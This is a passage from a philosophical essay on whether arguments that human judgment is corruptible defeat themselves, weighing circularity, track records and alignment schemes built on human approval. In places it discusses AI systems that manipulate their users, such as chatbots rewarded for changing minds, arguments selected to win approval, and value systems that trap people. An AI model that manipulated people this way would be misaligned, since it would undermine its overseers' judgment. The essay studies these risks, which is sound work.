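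"No reason" may be too strong. In one of Chevarie-Cossette's examples, Mike reads a newspaper headline about flooding in Hackney and then sees on the BBC's website that the weather there is sunny. The headline may be better described as an insufficient reason to believe that it is raining, because it could become a good reason again if Mike learned that the BBC's web team had been taking hallucinogenic drugs. Chevarie-Cossette accepts this weaker wording as a fallback, but adds that reasons for the error theory could never recover in this way, because we know in advance that any further arguments for it would be misleading too.

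The principle works very well against the global claim, at least if that claim means that no human judgment ever gives anyone a reason to believe anything. We know that if this were true, no human would have a reason to believe it, so we have no reason to believe it. The critic can show this without deriving a contradiction or asking anyone to alternate between accepting and rejecting the argument.

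Showing that the global claim defeats itself supports a conclusion only about that claim. We have no reason to believe that the number of stars is even, but that doesn't give us a reason to believe that it is odd. If people are entitled to trust their judgment until they have a reason not to, defeating the global claim removes one threat to that trust but leaves any others in place. For example, if the claim "Eric ought to suspend judgment about everything normative" is true, he ought to suspend judgment about that claim too, so he has insufficient reason to believe it. Chevarie-Cossette's principle therefore implies that Eric can't be confident he ought to suspend judgment, which Koon already admitted in his footnote. It doesn't follow that Eric should trust the opinions he formed on the drug, since he still has the bottle as evidence against them.

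The region claim is harder to reject this way, because it could be true while people had reasons to believe it. Those who believe it rely partly on experiments that anyone can check with abilities the claim doesn't cover. If the claim's truth would leave people with even one good reason to believe it, then we don't know that it is either false or unsupported, and the principle does not apply.

The critic can adapt the principle to cover sufficient reasons. Suppose we knew that if the region claim were true, the reasons for it would be too weak to justify belief. Then we would know that it was either false or insufficiently supported, and we shouldn't believe it. This version is a real threat to the region claim, which depends heavily on the comparison between minds and machine-learning systems. But the critic has to know that if the region claim is true, this comparison lies outside the region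 where human judgment is sound. On Dai's account, nobody can say exactly where that region ends. So the critic can't show that Dai's argument lies outside it, and Dai can't show that it lies inside.

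## Whether the critic can defend human judgment without circularity

Neither Dai nor his critic has settled whether his argument falls inside the region where human judgment is sound. She may accept this, because he made the accusation and she can leave him to prove it. Whether that is enough depends on what she wants the self-defeat reply to achieve.

The critic might use the self-defeat objection as a *shield*, to protect the claim that nobody has shown human judgment to be corruptible, or as a *vindication*, to support the claim that people can trust human judgment. Discrediting the only witness against a bookkeeper is enough to get him acquitted, but a charity thinking of putting him in charge of its pension fund would want more evidence that he can be trusted.

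An alignment proposal that makes considered human approval the final test of a system's behaviour puts human judgment in a similar position of trust. If the reply only defends against the objection, it gives the designers no reasons for trusting people's approval beyond those they already had. The obvious reason is that human judgment has done well so far, but assessing that record also requires human judgment.

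### The track-record argument

The philosopher William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined this problem for the senses. A woman looks out of her kitchen window and believes that there is a goldfinch outside. Her husband can check by looking too, but then he relies on his own eyes. A camera only postpones the difficulty, because someone has to look at the photograph. Even if ecologists could infer the bird's position, as astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune before anyone had seen it, their science would rest on observations. Suppose we check a large sample of such beliefs anyway:

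1. At one time, someone believed on the basis of her senses that there was a goldfinch outside, and there was.
2. At another time, someone believed on the basis of his senses that there was a tree in front of him, and there was.
3. And so on for many more cases, in which 97% of the beliefs turn out to be true.

So sense perception is a reliable source of beliefs.

An argument is *logically* circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. The track-record argument isn't logically circular, since its premises are about birds and trees. But nobody could accept those premises without trusting the senses, so anyone who uses the argument already assumes its conclusion in practice. Alston called this *epistemic* circularity. He found it plausible that any otherwise good argument for the reliability of memory, introspection or reasoning likewise has to draw on the faculty it defends.

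A critic who wanted to defend moral judgment could also compile a track record for it. Most people came to condemn slavery, and slavery is wrong. Most people think it is wrong to torture prisoners for fun, and they are right. But she has to use moral judgment to mark each of these answers correct.

Alston argued that this kind of circle can be harmless. Suppose a person is justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her whenever she seems to see one and has no strong reason to think otherwise. She doesn't first have to establish that her senses are reliable. She can therefore use beliefs like this one as premises, infer that her senses are reliable, and become justified in believing something she had previously only assumed. Alston thought it would be arbitrary to also require a justified belief that such appearances are trustworthy. If seeming to see a tree is not enough without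 that belief, it is hard to see why the two together would be enough without another belief about the combination. The requirements have to stop somewhere, and he thought they might as well stop at the appearance itself.

He accepted that the argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts her senses, since she will doubt the premises too. It can only reassure someone who relies on her senses in practice and wonders whether she has good reason to. He also accepted that nobody can have full assurance, because a person who insists on an argument for every premise will soon have to use the conclusion as one of them. He was less optimistic in 1993, when, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts, he observed that the same could be said for gazing into a crystal ball, since if it is reliable, its record will show that it is. He wrote that to offer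 this as a defence of the senses is to offer "a stone instead of bread".

Machuca objects that Alston avoids the regress by an arbitrary assumption, and that an opponent is equally entitled to assume the opposite, that a source gives us justified beliefs only if we are already justified in trusting it. He also points out that some philosophers would rather accept an infinite chain of reasons than a circle. The charge of arbitrariness is hard to answer, but it counts against almost any view on which people have justified beliefs, so we learn little from it about human values in particular. His other main objection matters more here. If our faculties are unreliable, the premises they supply support nothing, and whether they are reliable is what we wanted to know.

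A circular check can still be informative if it could have failed. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid said that using reason to prove that reason is reliable is like asking a man whether he is honest. The man will say yes whether he is or not. Comparing one look at something with another is a better test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion by the philosopher Alvin Goldman that if our eyes misled us at random, they would give us many inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. If they misled us systematically, we might never find out.

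The same is true of values. The experiments on the order of moral puzzles could have found that order doesn't affect people's moral judgments, but for the hard cases they found that it does. A corruption that changed all of someone's values in the same direction would still pass any check for consistency.

### Bergmann's condition

As Machuca explains, the philosopher Michael Bergmann thinks epistemic circularity is harmful if a person already has serious doubts about the source, or ought to have them, before she forms the circular belief, and harmless otherwise. A serious doubt is one that leads her to deny that the source is reliable or to suspend judgment about whether it is.

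In one of Bergmann's examples, a skeptical argument has persuaded Tom that he can't rely on his senses. A circular argument cannot restore his confidence, so he needs an independent check. Becky has never doubted her senses and is just curious about how she came to trust them. Bergmann thinks she has no reason to start worrying when she discovers that she did so by relying on them. Otherwise she would have to worry about every source of belief, and he finds such extreme skepticism highly implausible.

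Machuca suspects that many people in Becky's position would begin to have doubts, though he admits he hasn't tested this. He also argues that Bergmann's reason for reassuring Becky applies equally to Tom. If Becky need not doubt her senses because skepticism is implausible, then Tom should not have found the skeptical argument persuasive, and the circular argument justifies its conclusion even though it doesn't convince him. Machuca adds that even if accepting a circle is less objectionable than accepting skepticism, we may decline to accept either. He compares Bergmann's way out to waving a magic wand. Andrew Moon, who defends some circular reasoning, says that he is uncomfortable using his memory in believing that his memory is reliable, but that living with skepticism would probably be much worse for him.

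The comparison between Tom and Becky seems to cause trouble for Bergmann, but only because Tom got his doubts from philosophy. Suppose instead that Tom has failed an optician's test for colour vision. He can't dismiss this doubt on the grounds that skepticism is implausible, because it concerns one ability and comes from ordinary evidence. Nor can he remove it by looking at a tomato, judging it to be red and concluding that he was right. Doubts about corruption are often like this one, so Bergmann's condition can be useful here whatever we think of his answer to the skeptic.

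His condition may still be too lenient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Jonathan Vogel in which Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, though she has no idea whether it is reliable. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is very accurate. She has clearly learned nothing, even though nobody has raised any doubt about the gauge. A company would make the same mistake if it concluded that users are good raters of its AI system's answers because they often approved of good ones, when its only evidence that those answers were good was the users' approval.

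### Whether the evidence of corruption creates the doubt

According to Reed's *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), Bergmann concedes that circular beliefs cannot answer a person's doubts about her faculties, but holds that people don't have such doubts, so circular beliefs rarely have to answer them. That may be true of most people and their eyesight, but alignment researchers who take Dai seriously do have doubts about their faculties.

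The critic can reply that what matters is whether they *ought* to have doubts. If the self-defeat reply shields them from Dai's argument, that argument gives them no good reason to doubt human judgment, and they can return to trusting it as Becky trusts her eyes. This would be a good answer if Dai's argument were the only source of doubt. But the experiments on moral puzzles and persuasion independently give good reason for serious doubt about people's verdicts on hard moral cases, and about opinions they form while talking to a skilled persuader. On these subjects Bergmann's condition rules out a circular defence. For example, a woman who has just spent an hour with such a persuader learns little by asking herself whether she still judges well.

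The evidence gives no comparable reason to doubt that torturing prisoners for fun is wrong, so if Bergmann is right, the critic can justify that kind of judgment with circular reasoning, and the circularity is harmless. Cases like Dai's game of sentient creatures are harder, because the main reason for doubt there is his analogy with machine learning, and the critic may still use her shield against that.

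But she can't easily turn this into a vindication of human judgment, even with Alston's help. Alston took a source's reliability to be its tendency to produce true beliefs in the sorts of situations where it normally operates, and he said explicitly that this does not cover every imaginable situation. A perfect record of moral judgment would therefore show, at most, that people judge well in the cases they usually meet. Dai agrees that they do, but he worries about the cases they don't usually meet.

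To extend the record to unfamiliar cases, the critic needs an assumption about how those cases resemble the familiar ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI safety, gives an example in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He imagines drawing nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the maker of the urn picked a number between 0 and 1 at random and made it every ball's chance of being red, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten red balls and ten white ones, seven of the eleven left are red, so the chance is 7/11. Two people can therefore agree about the record and make opposite predictions. Dai and his critic can likewise agree that people have mostly judged familiar cases well, and still disagree about the next strange one. When an AI system has searched for the argument most likely to win someone over, the old record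 is a poor guide to how well she will judge it, because the argument was selected for its effect on her.

### The argument that evolution favours true beliefs

The critic might look beyond the record to biology for support. Machuca sets out an evolutionary argument in defence of our faculties. It shares its first two premises, about what natural selection shaped and what it favours, with the evolutionary argument against them. Its third premise is that forming mostly true beliefs helps survival and reproduction more than forming beliefs that are not mostly true, and its conclusion is that we are justified in believing that our faculties are reliable.

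Like the debunker, the vindicator must use the faculties in question, so her argument is epistemically circular in both its premises and its inference. The argument is less suspect when offered as an explanation. Machuca quotes W. V. O. Quine, who took for granted that generalizing from experience works, without trying to persuade doubters, and observed that Darwin's theory, if true, helps explain why.

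This circularity, together with the self-defeat of the opposing argument, leads Machuca to suspend judgment about our faculties as a whole. The more immediate problem for a critic of Dai is that, even if the circularity is acceptable, the evolutionary argument gives little reassurance about values in unfamiliar situations, which is where she needs it. It is hard to see how an ancestor could have had more children by being right about the moral status of simulated creatures, or about how to weigh the interests of a billion strangers.

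### Nagel and Yudkowsky on using reason to judge reason

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask for an independent defence of reason. Thomas Nagel argues in *The Last Word* (1997) that anyone who challenges reason has to offer reasons, and that everyone has to assess those reasons by reasoning. He denies that defending reason by reasoning begs the question, because that charge implies that we could instead suspend judgment about the disputed claim while we examine the case for and against it. We can do this with a claim about goldfinches, but we can't suspend reasoning while we examine the case against reasoning. He thinks that criticizing ourselves from the outside, as psychologists might, fails if we extend it to all human thought.

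Nagel's point is very effective against the global claim that no human judgment deserves trust. In his *Review of Thomas Nagel, The Last Word*, Simon Blackburn agrees that we should beat the relativist in ordinary disputes. If someone says that double-blind drug trials are just a Western habit, we can answer that nobody has a better way to test drugs. But Blackburn objects that Nagel treats such victories as if they also established a harmony between our minds and an order of reasons independent of us. They don't, and neither does the self-defeat reply. It can show that we have to rely on human judgment, but that judgment could still be systematically wrong.

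Yudkowsky also thinks that we can only examine our minds with our minds, but his conclusion is less comfortable for the critic. Asked whether he should trust his brain, he answers, "Obviously not; it doesn't always work." How far he should trust it depends on the problem, and evolution gives him grounds for both doubt and some confidence. Natural selection fitted the brain for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, but it would quickly have eliminated a brain that expected the opposite of whatever had happened before. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who reason this way. When asked why they keep using a method that never works, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" Their reasoning is as consistent as ours, so consistency alone can't make ours good.

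Yudkowsky admits that his own justifications are circular, but he distinguishes them from ordinary circular logic. His example is a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, one saying that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If the first sentence were a good reason to believe the second, people could discover facts about the universe without observing it. We have a plausible account of how the brain came to match the facts, but no such account for the sheet. We use our brains to give that account, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have a precise test that separates good loops from bad ones. He relies on common sense to tell them apart.

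He insists that such loops, though unavoidable, don't make anything immune from questioning. People who lose their faith in the Bible, he says, notice unanswered prayers, or a story that makes no sense on its own terms, and use the rest of their abilities to question what they believed, rather than emptying their minds and starting again. Someone who recovers from a corrupted value presumably does much the same. Critics who answer every doubt about human judgment by saying that the doubter is using human judgment would leave such a person no way to recover.

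### Whether the protection extends to values

Even if Nagel and Yudkowsky are right that we can't do without reasoning, it doesn't follow that any particular value is indispensable. The man whose friends taught him to despise foreigners needs logic, and probably some moral ideas, to ask whether his contempt is fair, but he doesn't need the contempt.

Nagel defends the objectivity of ethics more cautiously than that of logic. He compares ethics to early speculation about the cosmos, when there was no guarantee that people could discover anything beyond what their senses told them. He says only the results of moral reasoning will show whether it has a real subject, so his defense does not guarantee any moral verdict in advance.

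A. W. Moore's *One or Two Dogmas of Objectivism* takes the point further. Even if moral reasoning is inescapable, as Nagel says, every particular form it takes may still be subjective, meaning that it holds only from some point of view. We can also stop thinking in certain terms altogether, as someone might who gave up the idea of family honour. A subjective belief is not a corrupted one, and Moore thinks it can be true, but his objection also applies to corruption. If the only thing we can't escape is having *some* way of deciding what to do, that is no evidence that our present way is a good one.

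Some moral judgments are secure for a different reason. Blackburn says that if he calls the Holocaust terrible and a relativist recommends ironic detachment, he is right and the relativist is wrong. He is more certain of this than he could be of any theory that counted against it. The critic can fairly rely on such certainties, but they fall well short of covering cases like the sentient creatures in Dai's game.

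### Which side has more to prove

Machuca may well be right that the case for our faculties as a whole and the case against them are equally bad. On narrower questions, though, the critic has an advantage, which a variation on Reid's example of the honest man shows. A man's claim to be honest is no evidence that he is, because a liar would say it too. But if he says that he sometimes lies, then either he does or he has just told a lie. Similarly, if many careful readers find Dai's argument convincing, either it is sound or they have fallen for a persuasive but mistaken argument, which is one of the things he warned about. This proves only that human reasoning sometimes fails, which hardly anybody denies. The vindicator can't prove even a similarly modest conclusion this way, because people with bad judgment could also be convinced that their judgment was good.

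The burden of proof depends on what each side claims. If Dai says that people judge well only in a small region, he has to support that claim, and the critic can challenge it without proving that people judge well elsewhere. But a designer who makes people's approval the final test of what an AI system does in strange new situations is assuming that people judge well there, whether or not she says so, and discrediting Dai doesn't show that they do. Someone can object to relying on that approval without claiming that it will fail, just as an engineer can refuse to open an untested bridge without believing that it will collapse.

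The critic's best remaining answer is that trust is the default and needs no evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a view of this kind held by Crispin Wright, who thinks we are entitled to assume that our basic faculties are reliable because we couldn't inquire into anything otherwise. One objection is that this gives a practical reason to make the assumption but no reason to think it true. Even setting that objection aside, the entitlement covers only what we can't do without. We can't do without perception or inference, but we can easily do without treating someone's approval as final when it comes at the end of a long conversation with a system built to win it. Giving up on human judgment altogether wouldn't solve the problem, since, as Yudkowsky points out, he would still be the one deciding if he chose to trust a computer program instead. Designers therefore have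 to choose between human judgments made under different conditions.

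## Claims that accuse only part of human judgment

A designer who prefers human judgments made under some conditions to those made under others assumes that corruption is partial. This assumption seems to give Dai's defenders an easy answer to the self-defeat reply. If only part of human judgment is unreliable, people can use the rest of it to find that out. Debunkers similarly restrict their suspicion to one subject, such as morality. A claim about corruption can also be limited to some kinds of input, some times or some people.

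Each of these limits helps only if the corruptibility argument falls outside the part of human judgment that the claim covers. Whether it does can depend on who is thinking the argument through, and when.

### The judge and the label

A judge takes a medicine that impairs her reasoning from six to nine in the evening, the hours when she usually drafts her sentences. She can't feel the impairment, but she reads the label and concludes that she shouldn't trust the sentences she drafts during those hours.

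If she works this out at noon, the self-defeat charge is weak, because her conclusion covers only three hours of the day and noon falls outside them. A critic would have to argue that because she reasons badly at seven, she also reasons badly at noon, and nothing on the label supports that.

Now suppose she first reads the label at seven, with a burglar's sentence half-written on her desk. She reasons exactly as before, but this time the charge of self-defeat is strong. If the drug can distort her view of what a burglar deserves, it can also distort her view of what the label implies, so she has reason to doubt the inference as well as the sentence. As in Koon's story about Eric, this gives her no reason to go back to trusting the sentence. But she may be able to rely on judgment from outside the three hours, by following a note she wrote to herself at noon or phoning a colleague who hasn't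 taken the drug.

Finally, suppose the label is smudged, so she can see that the drug acts for three hours a day but not which three. At any moment, including when she works this out, there is a one in eight chance that the drug is affecting her. She therefore has some reason to doubt her inference, and thinking about it for longer won't remove the doubt, since the drug may be affecting that thinking too. The more of her judgment the label covers, the less she can trust her reading of it. If the smudged label listed twenty-one hours instead of three, the odds would be seven to one that she was reading it while the drug was affecting her.

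Dai's region claim resembles this last label, because nobody can say exactly where his safe region ends. But the odds don't apply directly to Dai, because the judge might pick up her medicine at any hour, while he chose to start from engineering results that anyone can reproduce. His critic has to argue that he left the safe region somewhere between those results and his conclusion.

### Whether Dai's argument is the kind of input he warns about

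The claim that is easiest to defend by pointing to what it is based on is that people shouldn't trust opinions they form while talking to a skilled persuader. Whether this claim undermines itself depends on how someone came to believe it. A student who reads the persuasion trials and draws the conclusion herself isn't relying on the kind of opinion the claim warns about. If she accepts it while talking to a chatbot that its owner rewards for changing people's minds, she is relying on that kind of opinion, even if the chatbot cites the same trials. She can fix this by ending the conversation and checking the trials.

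A claim can also accuse one way of judging without accusing another. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who writes the Alignment Newsletter, told Dai that he expected quick, intuitive value judgments to be horribly wrong anywhere outside current environments, but didn't find it obvious that the same was true of explicit reasoning. The self-defeat reply barely applies to this claim, because nobody reaches it by a quick, intuitive value judgment.

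Dai can't avoid the objection so easily, because he is also suspicious of explicit reasoning. His own argument is abstract and, by his account, new. In 2018 he asked why he seemed to be the first person to point out, or at least publicize, the parallel between machine-learning failures and human ones. Another participant answered that he had seen many discussions of the same problems under other names. The critic can say that if Dai is right about persuasive arguments and unfamiliar subjects, readers should be wary of his argument too.

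The first half of this objection, about persuasiveness, is fairly weak. Dai reported that when he had previously raised the matter with people working on machine-learning safety, most of them had said nothing. Shah thought the silence was a weak sign of agreement, since people who disagree are more likely to comment, and he guessed that in private most researchers would call the problem worth thinking about. Even if he was right, that is much milder persuasion than we would expect from an argument that gets past people's defences.

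The second half, about unfamiliarity, is harder to answer. The best available reply is Shah's point that explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the ancestral environment. Our ancestors never had to work out the orbit of Neptune, for example. Shah added that image classifiers, by contrast, fail on altered pictures very close to the ones they learned from. So people may still be able to handle an argument that is new and abstract.

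This reply weakens Dai's worry. If explicit reasoning works well on unfamiliar subjects, it may also work well on the moral status of the creatures in his computer game. A defender who wants to keep both the argument and the worry has to explain why reasoning would succeed on one strange subject and fail on the other.

Feedback is one possible difference. Astronomers could discover their mistakes when planets weren't where they had predicted. Moral philosophers have had nothing comparable, and Shah remarked that thousands of years of effort to work out what is good had produced little consensus. If reasoning about unfamiliar subjects goes well when something corrects it, the corruptibility argument should be more reliable than most moral philosophy but less reliable than astronomy, because people can test only parts of it. Psychologists could present volunteers with situations further and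 further from ordinary life and measure how often irrelevant details change their answers. If the answers became steadily less stable, the region claim would depend less on the analogy with machines, and the critic would have less to object to. If they didn't, the results would count against the claim whether or not it defeats itself. Nobody can test in this way whether a particular answer about the creatures is correct.

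On balance, Shah agreed with Dai that very persuasive wrong arguments probably exist. He thought the case for this was less clear than the case for failures of quick judgment, and that seems right.

### Limits on time and on persons

A claim that human judgment will become unreliable after long contact with powerful, persuasive AI gives no reason to doubt judgments people made earlier. Dai published his argument before the chatbots in the persuasion trials existed, so such a claim doesn't undermine his reasoning. People who assess the argument later, perhaps with an AI system's help, can't be as sure that it doesn't undermine theirs.

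Limits of this kind depend on the earlier judgment being better, and sometimes it isn't. Shah mentioned the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who said that waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique, agreed to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. Anyone who always trusted the judgment made before an overwhelming experience would have to count his change of mind as corruption. The judge knows from the label that her judgment is worse in the evening than in the morning. Without something like a label, the fact that one opinion came first is no reason to prefer it.

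Corruption may also have no clear starting time. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Dai discussed whether people and AI systems that correct each other would end up with the right values. One commenter pointed out that the AI would help shape the society in which people grow up, and those people would then correct the AI. He asked whether a series of steps, each of which seemed good and reasonable to the people alive at the time, could lead to a future that we would rightly reject. If so, no generation would notice a starting point, because each would see very little change from the one before.

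A claim that only some people's judgment is corrupt escapes self-defeat most easily. Someone can consistently say that other people's judgment is corrupt and hers isn't, but she needs evidence that she is an exception, and her own impression is poor evidence. The philosophers who said that their opinions about the trolley problem were stable shifted as much as the rest. A reader who agrees with Dai that perhaps only a small fraction of people would reason their way to correct judgments ought to wonder whether she is in that fraction.

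Limiting the claim to certain people avoids self-defeat, but it doesn't settle who the corrupted ones are, because everyone else can draw the same sort of line. Dai said he might be willing to manipulate someone's values if they were very likely to be wrong, for instance if all she wanted was to maximize the glory of her god, and especially if she was trying to manipulate his. She could say the same about Dai. He thought she would have the advantage, since a person who believes she needs no further moral development can tell her AI to block any message that might change her, and he can't do that without giving up his own development.

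The limit is more useful to a person who counts herself among those affected. The judge at seven does this when she calls her colleague. It works as long as someone competent has not had the same exposure and she can still recognize who that is.

### Who draws the boundary

Every partial claim implies a boundary between reliable and unreliable judgment, and people have to use their judgment to locate it. This boundary problem is less damaging than the self-defeat reply, though the two can look alike, because a person can know which side of a boundary something is on without knowing exactly where the boundary is. At noon, the judge doesn't have to know whether the drug takes effect at 5:40 or 6:00. To answer the self-defeat reply, a defender only has to show that the argument for the partial claim is on the reliable side.

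Anyone who wants to act on the claim has to know more. The judge could leave a wide margin and stop work at four, but she would lose two hours of work a day. Wide margins can do much more harm in the case of AI. Dai observed that an AI that is too cautious about influencing its user may be unable to decide anything, or may make many poor decisions that merely seem safe. One that isn't cautious enough may corrupt the user even while trying hard not to.

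*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a memo from January 2024, defines the boundary problem exactly. It concerns a future in which people have a superintelligent AI that does what they want, and have time to reflect on their values. It compares value systems with the one a given person would reach through a perfect process of reflection. A value system is good for her if it is at least half as good as that one, and bad if it is at most 1% as good. It is viral if merely considering it gives her more than a 50% chance of adopting it permanently. A trap is a value system that is viral and bad.

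People therefore have two conflicting aims. They need to consider many value systems, or they may settle on a poor one too early, which gives them something like a duty to listen. They also need to avoid traps, and considering a trap is usually enough to fall into it. The best value systems will probably be viral too, because people are generally easier to convince of true things than false ones. So people would have to tell good viral ideas from bad ones without considering either.

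The corruptibility argument is clearly not a trap in this sense, since many people have considered it and then ignored it or accepted only part of it. Readers can therefore examine it at length with little risk of losing their ability to object, though this doesn't show that the argument is correct.

The memo also describes ways to learn about an idea without fully considering it. One uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Alice could prove to Bob that her value system has some property they both think a good value system should have, without telling him the details. Another method would use an AI that can simulate people considering new ideas. By looking inside the simulation, the AI might detect whether an argument persuades someone because she follows its reasoning or because it exploits a weakness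 in her brain.

Both methods reduce how much Bob has to risk, but neither removes the need for judgment. Alice and Bob still have to choose the property, and somebody has to decide which ways of becoming convinced are legitimate. A reader of the memo doubted that anyone could list the legitimate ways in advance, because the range of possible values is so large. It helps that people could make these choices calmly beforehand, as the judge does when she writes her note at noon.

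### Instinct against reflection

Dai had named reflection as a safeguard. A commenter called cousin_it disagreed. He felt that reflection is "divergent and unsafe" and that low-level instincts are the safety checks. He gave the example of someone whose grand theory of society implies that he should kill a class of people to bring about a golden age, but who feels instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

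The example is powerful, and history contains real cases of it. Instinct is most reliable there, because killing is among the oldest and most familiar moral problems. Dai replied with his questions about the creatures in the computer game, which gut instincts have had no chance to learn about. He agreed that reflection goes wrong fairly often, but he thought the only remedy was to try to work out how to reflect better, perhaps with the help of AI.

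Both seem to be right about their own examples. People can reject a theory on instinct if it recommends mass murder, but few have any instinct about whether deleting one of two identical copies of a creature is murder. Someone who trusted only her instincts could also neither make nor refute Dai's corruptibility argument, since hardly anybody has a gut feeling about how far minds resemble image classifiers.

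Dai also hoped that intuition and explicit reasoning could check each other, but this helps only to the extent that they fail in different cases. If each is wrong in one case out of ten and their failures are unrelated, both will be wrong in only one case out of a hundred. If they always fail in the same cases, the second adds nothing. Dai conceded that motivated thinking can mislead both. One may also feel so certain that it overrides the other, and even when they disagree, it isn't clear what a person who is confused about her values can safely do.

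Dai wondered whether anyone had tried this kind of cross-checking to protect machine-learning systems from adversarial examples. Shah answered, based on conversations with other researchers, that an input that fools one deep-learning system tends to fool others with different designs, so combining several mostly doesn't help. He had also heard that some quite different methods, which roughly compare an image with the most similar known ones, were harder to fool, but he didn't know whether anyone had combined them with deep learning. Intuition and reasoning may differ from each other more than two deep-learning systems do, but if the analogy holds, cross-checking them protects decently against accidents and much less against a persuader who searches for arguments that satisfy both.

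### People who choose their own inputs

Another response to the boundary problem is Dai's suggestion that an AI should answer to idealized humans. Shah first objected that such people, living in a safe, familiar environment, would be judging our circumstances from afar. Those circumstances would be unfamiliar to them, so by Dai's own reasoning we shouldn't trust their judgment. Shah preferred real people who had to live with the results, which was why he brought up Hitchens.

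Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that Shah had misunderstood the idealization. The idealized people can choose whatever experiences they believe are best for reaching correct views, while real people get whatever technology and competition happen to impose on them. Dai added that the idealized people could wait to broaden their experience until they had worked out how to do so safely. Shah withdrew the objection.

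On this account, the people whose judgment is in question decide for themselves which ideas are safe to consider, and they widen that boundary as they learn. This is still circular, because they decide using judgment they haven't yet tested on those ideas. But they do so without hurry and without anyone trying to manipulate them, and the evidence on persuasion suggests that both conditions make a difference.

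Christiano accepted that some problems would remain. Idealized people might conclude that they were living in a simulation and behave differently as a result. They might also put the interests of their idealized selves ahead of those of the real people they were supposed to represent. Shah thought, for example, that an idealized person would choose not to be waterboarded, even if the experience was important for deciding what should happen to someone else.

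Someone also has to choose the idealization. A writer on metaethics imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist who learns that it would do the same to her. If her idealized self reads it, she will come to find egoism a more compelling vision of life, but if she avoids it, she may miss something. Christiano leaves the decision to the idealized altruist, who has to make it without knowing what the novel contains and will probably be glad of whatever she chooses.

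### Processes that correct themselves

A more optimistic answer is that people don't have to find the boundary as long as they start near enough to the truth. Christiano had argued similarly that an AI doesn't have to share its overseer's preferences exactly. If it knows them approximately, it knows the overseer would want the approximation to get better, so it will try to improve it. He called the set of starting points from which this works a basin of attraction, by analogy with a valley whose slopes all drain into one lake.

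In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Dai objected that the overseer's own preferences may be distorted. His examples include placing too much weight on a contemporary ideology, having no interest in arguments against one's moral beliefs, and giving people social status for moral certainty. An AI that faithfully helped such an overseer might never lead her to the values she would have without these distortions, unless there is also a broad basin of attraction around human values.

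A commenter guessed that, if people are careful enough, a process that tries to work out values roughly as humans do could remove mistakes faster than it adds them, provided it starts out close enough. The process would look for mistakes in its reasoning using its current best guess about what counts as a mistake. He was hopeful because he thought broad principles of learning are harder to get wrong than particular values, and that good principles tend to correct themselves because people can see which ones are useful in practice.

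A simple calculation shows how much depends on the words "close enough". Suppose three people settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and each independently gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. The majority will be wrong about 35% of the time. If the three learn from the majority's answers until each is wrong 35% of the time, the next round of voting lowers the error rate to about 28%, and further rounds bring it close to zero. But if each starts out wrong 60% of the time, the first round raises the rate to about 65%, the second to about 72%, and further rounds bring it close to 100%. In both cases the three agree with one another more and more, so they can't tell from their growing agreement whether they are becoming more accurate or less.

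The corruptibility argument could be an example of such a process, with people using their reasoning to find a flaw in their values. But if people start too far away, the argument might be one of the mistakes the process adds. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He estimated that the equivalent of three people were working full time on how philosophical reasoning works, or on people's preferences about their own preferences, in relation to AI risk, and he called this a generous overestimate. He thought that unless this changed, things would go well only if the basin happened to be broad in every direction.

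One of the memo's readers suggested a simpler rule that doesn't require people to know how close they are. We would accept a duty to listen to a value system only if it endorses continuing to listen to others, and we would cultivate an "allergy" to those that forbid it. Before people have decided whether a movement's values are good, they can often see whether it tells its members not to read its critics. Another reader similarly proposed checking whether someone could still be talked out of a belief, because the distinctive feature of a trap is that nobody gets out.

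The discussion of the memo also raised the worry that sneakier value systems could trap people without setting off the allergy. A movement might praise open discussion while gradually making its members bored with it. The rule seems to count against some good commitments. A man who refuses to hear another argument for killing a class of people has stopped listening, but cousin_it would say that his safety check is working.

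Applying the rule to the corruptibility argument reveals a danger opposite to self-defeat. Someone who believes that persuasive arguments can corrupt her could dismiss every good objection to that belief because it is persuasive. Her position would then be immune to criticism and would set off the allergy. Dai doesn't hold this version. He didn't want people to cut themselves off from outside contact, and he spent much of the discussion answering objections.

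### Conditions for escaping self-defeat

Someone who claims that only part of human judgment is corruptible needs a reason for that limit other than wanting to save her argument. If she says that all abstract reasoning about values is unreliable except her own, she is consistent but gives nobody a reason to believe the exception. The judge has such a reason, because the label specifies the hours whether or not they suit her.

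The defender also needs evidence that her argument relies only on judgment the claim doesn't accuse, and that evidence must itself come from such judgment. Thorough corruption would be like a version of the drug that also made people believe it was noon. The judge could read the label at seven, feel sure that she was safe, and carry on sentencing. To find out the real time, she would need a clock or a colleague that the drug couldn't affect.

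Finally, whoever assesses the argument has to use judgment that the claim doesn't call into question. The same claim can therefore undermine itself for one person but not another, or for the judge at one hour but not another.

The claim about opinions formed in conversation with skilled persuaders meets all of these conditions for anyone who checks the trials herself, and so does the claim that quick value judgments are unstable in hard cases. The region claim meets the first condition, because Dai drew his limit from how machine-learning systems fail. It meets the second only in part, since nobody has tested the analogy behind it. Even without that analogy, the narrower claims are enough to support Dai's advice that designers shouldn't start by assuming humans are safe.

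## How far a fallible judge should distrust herself

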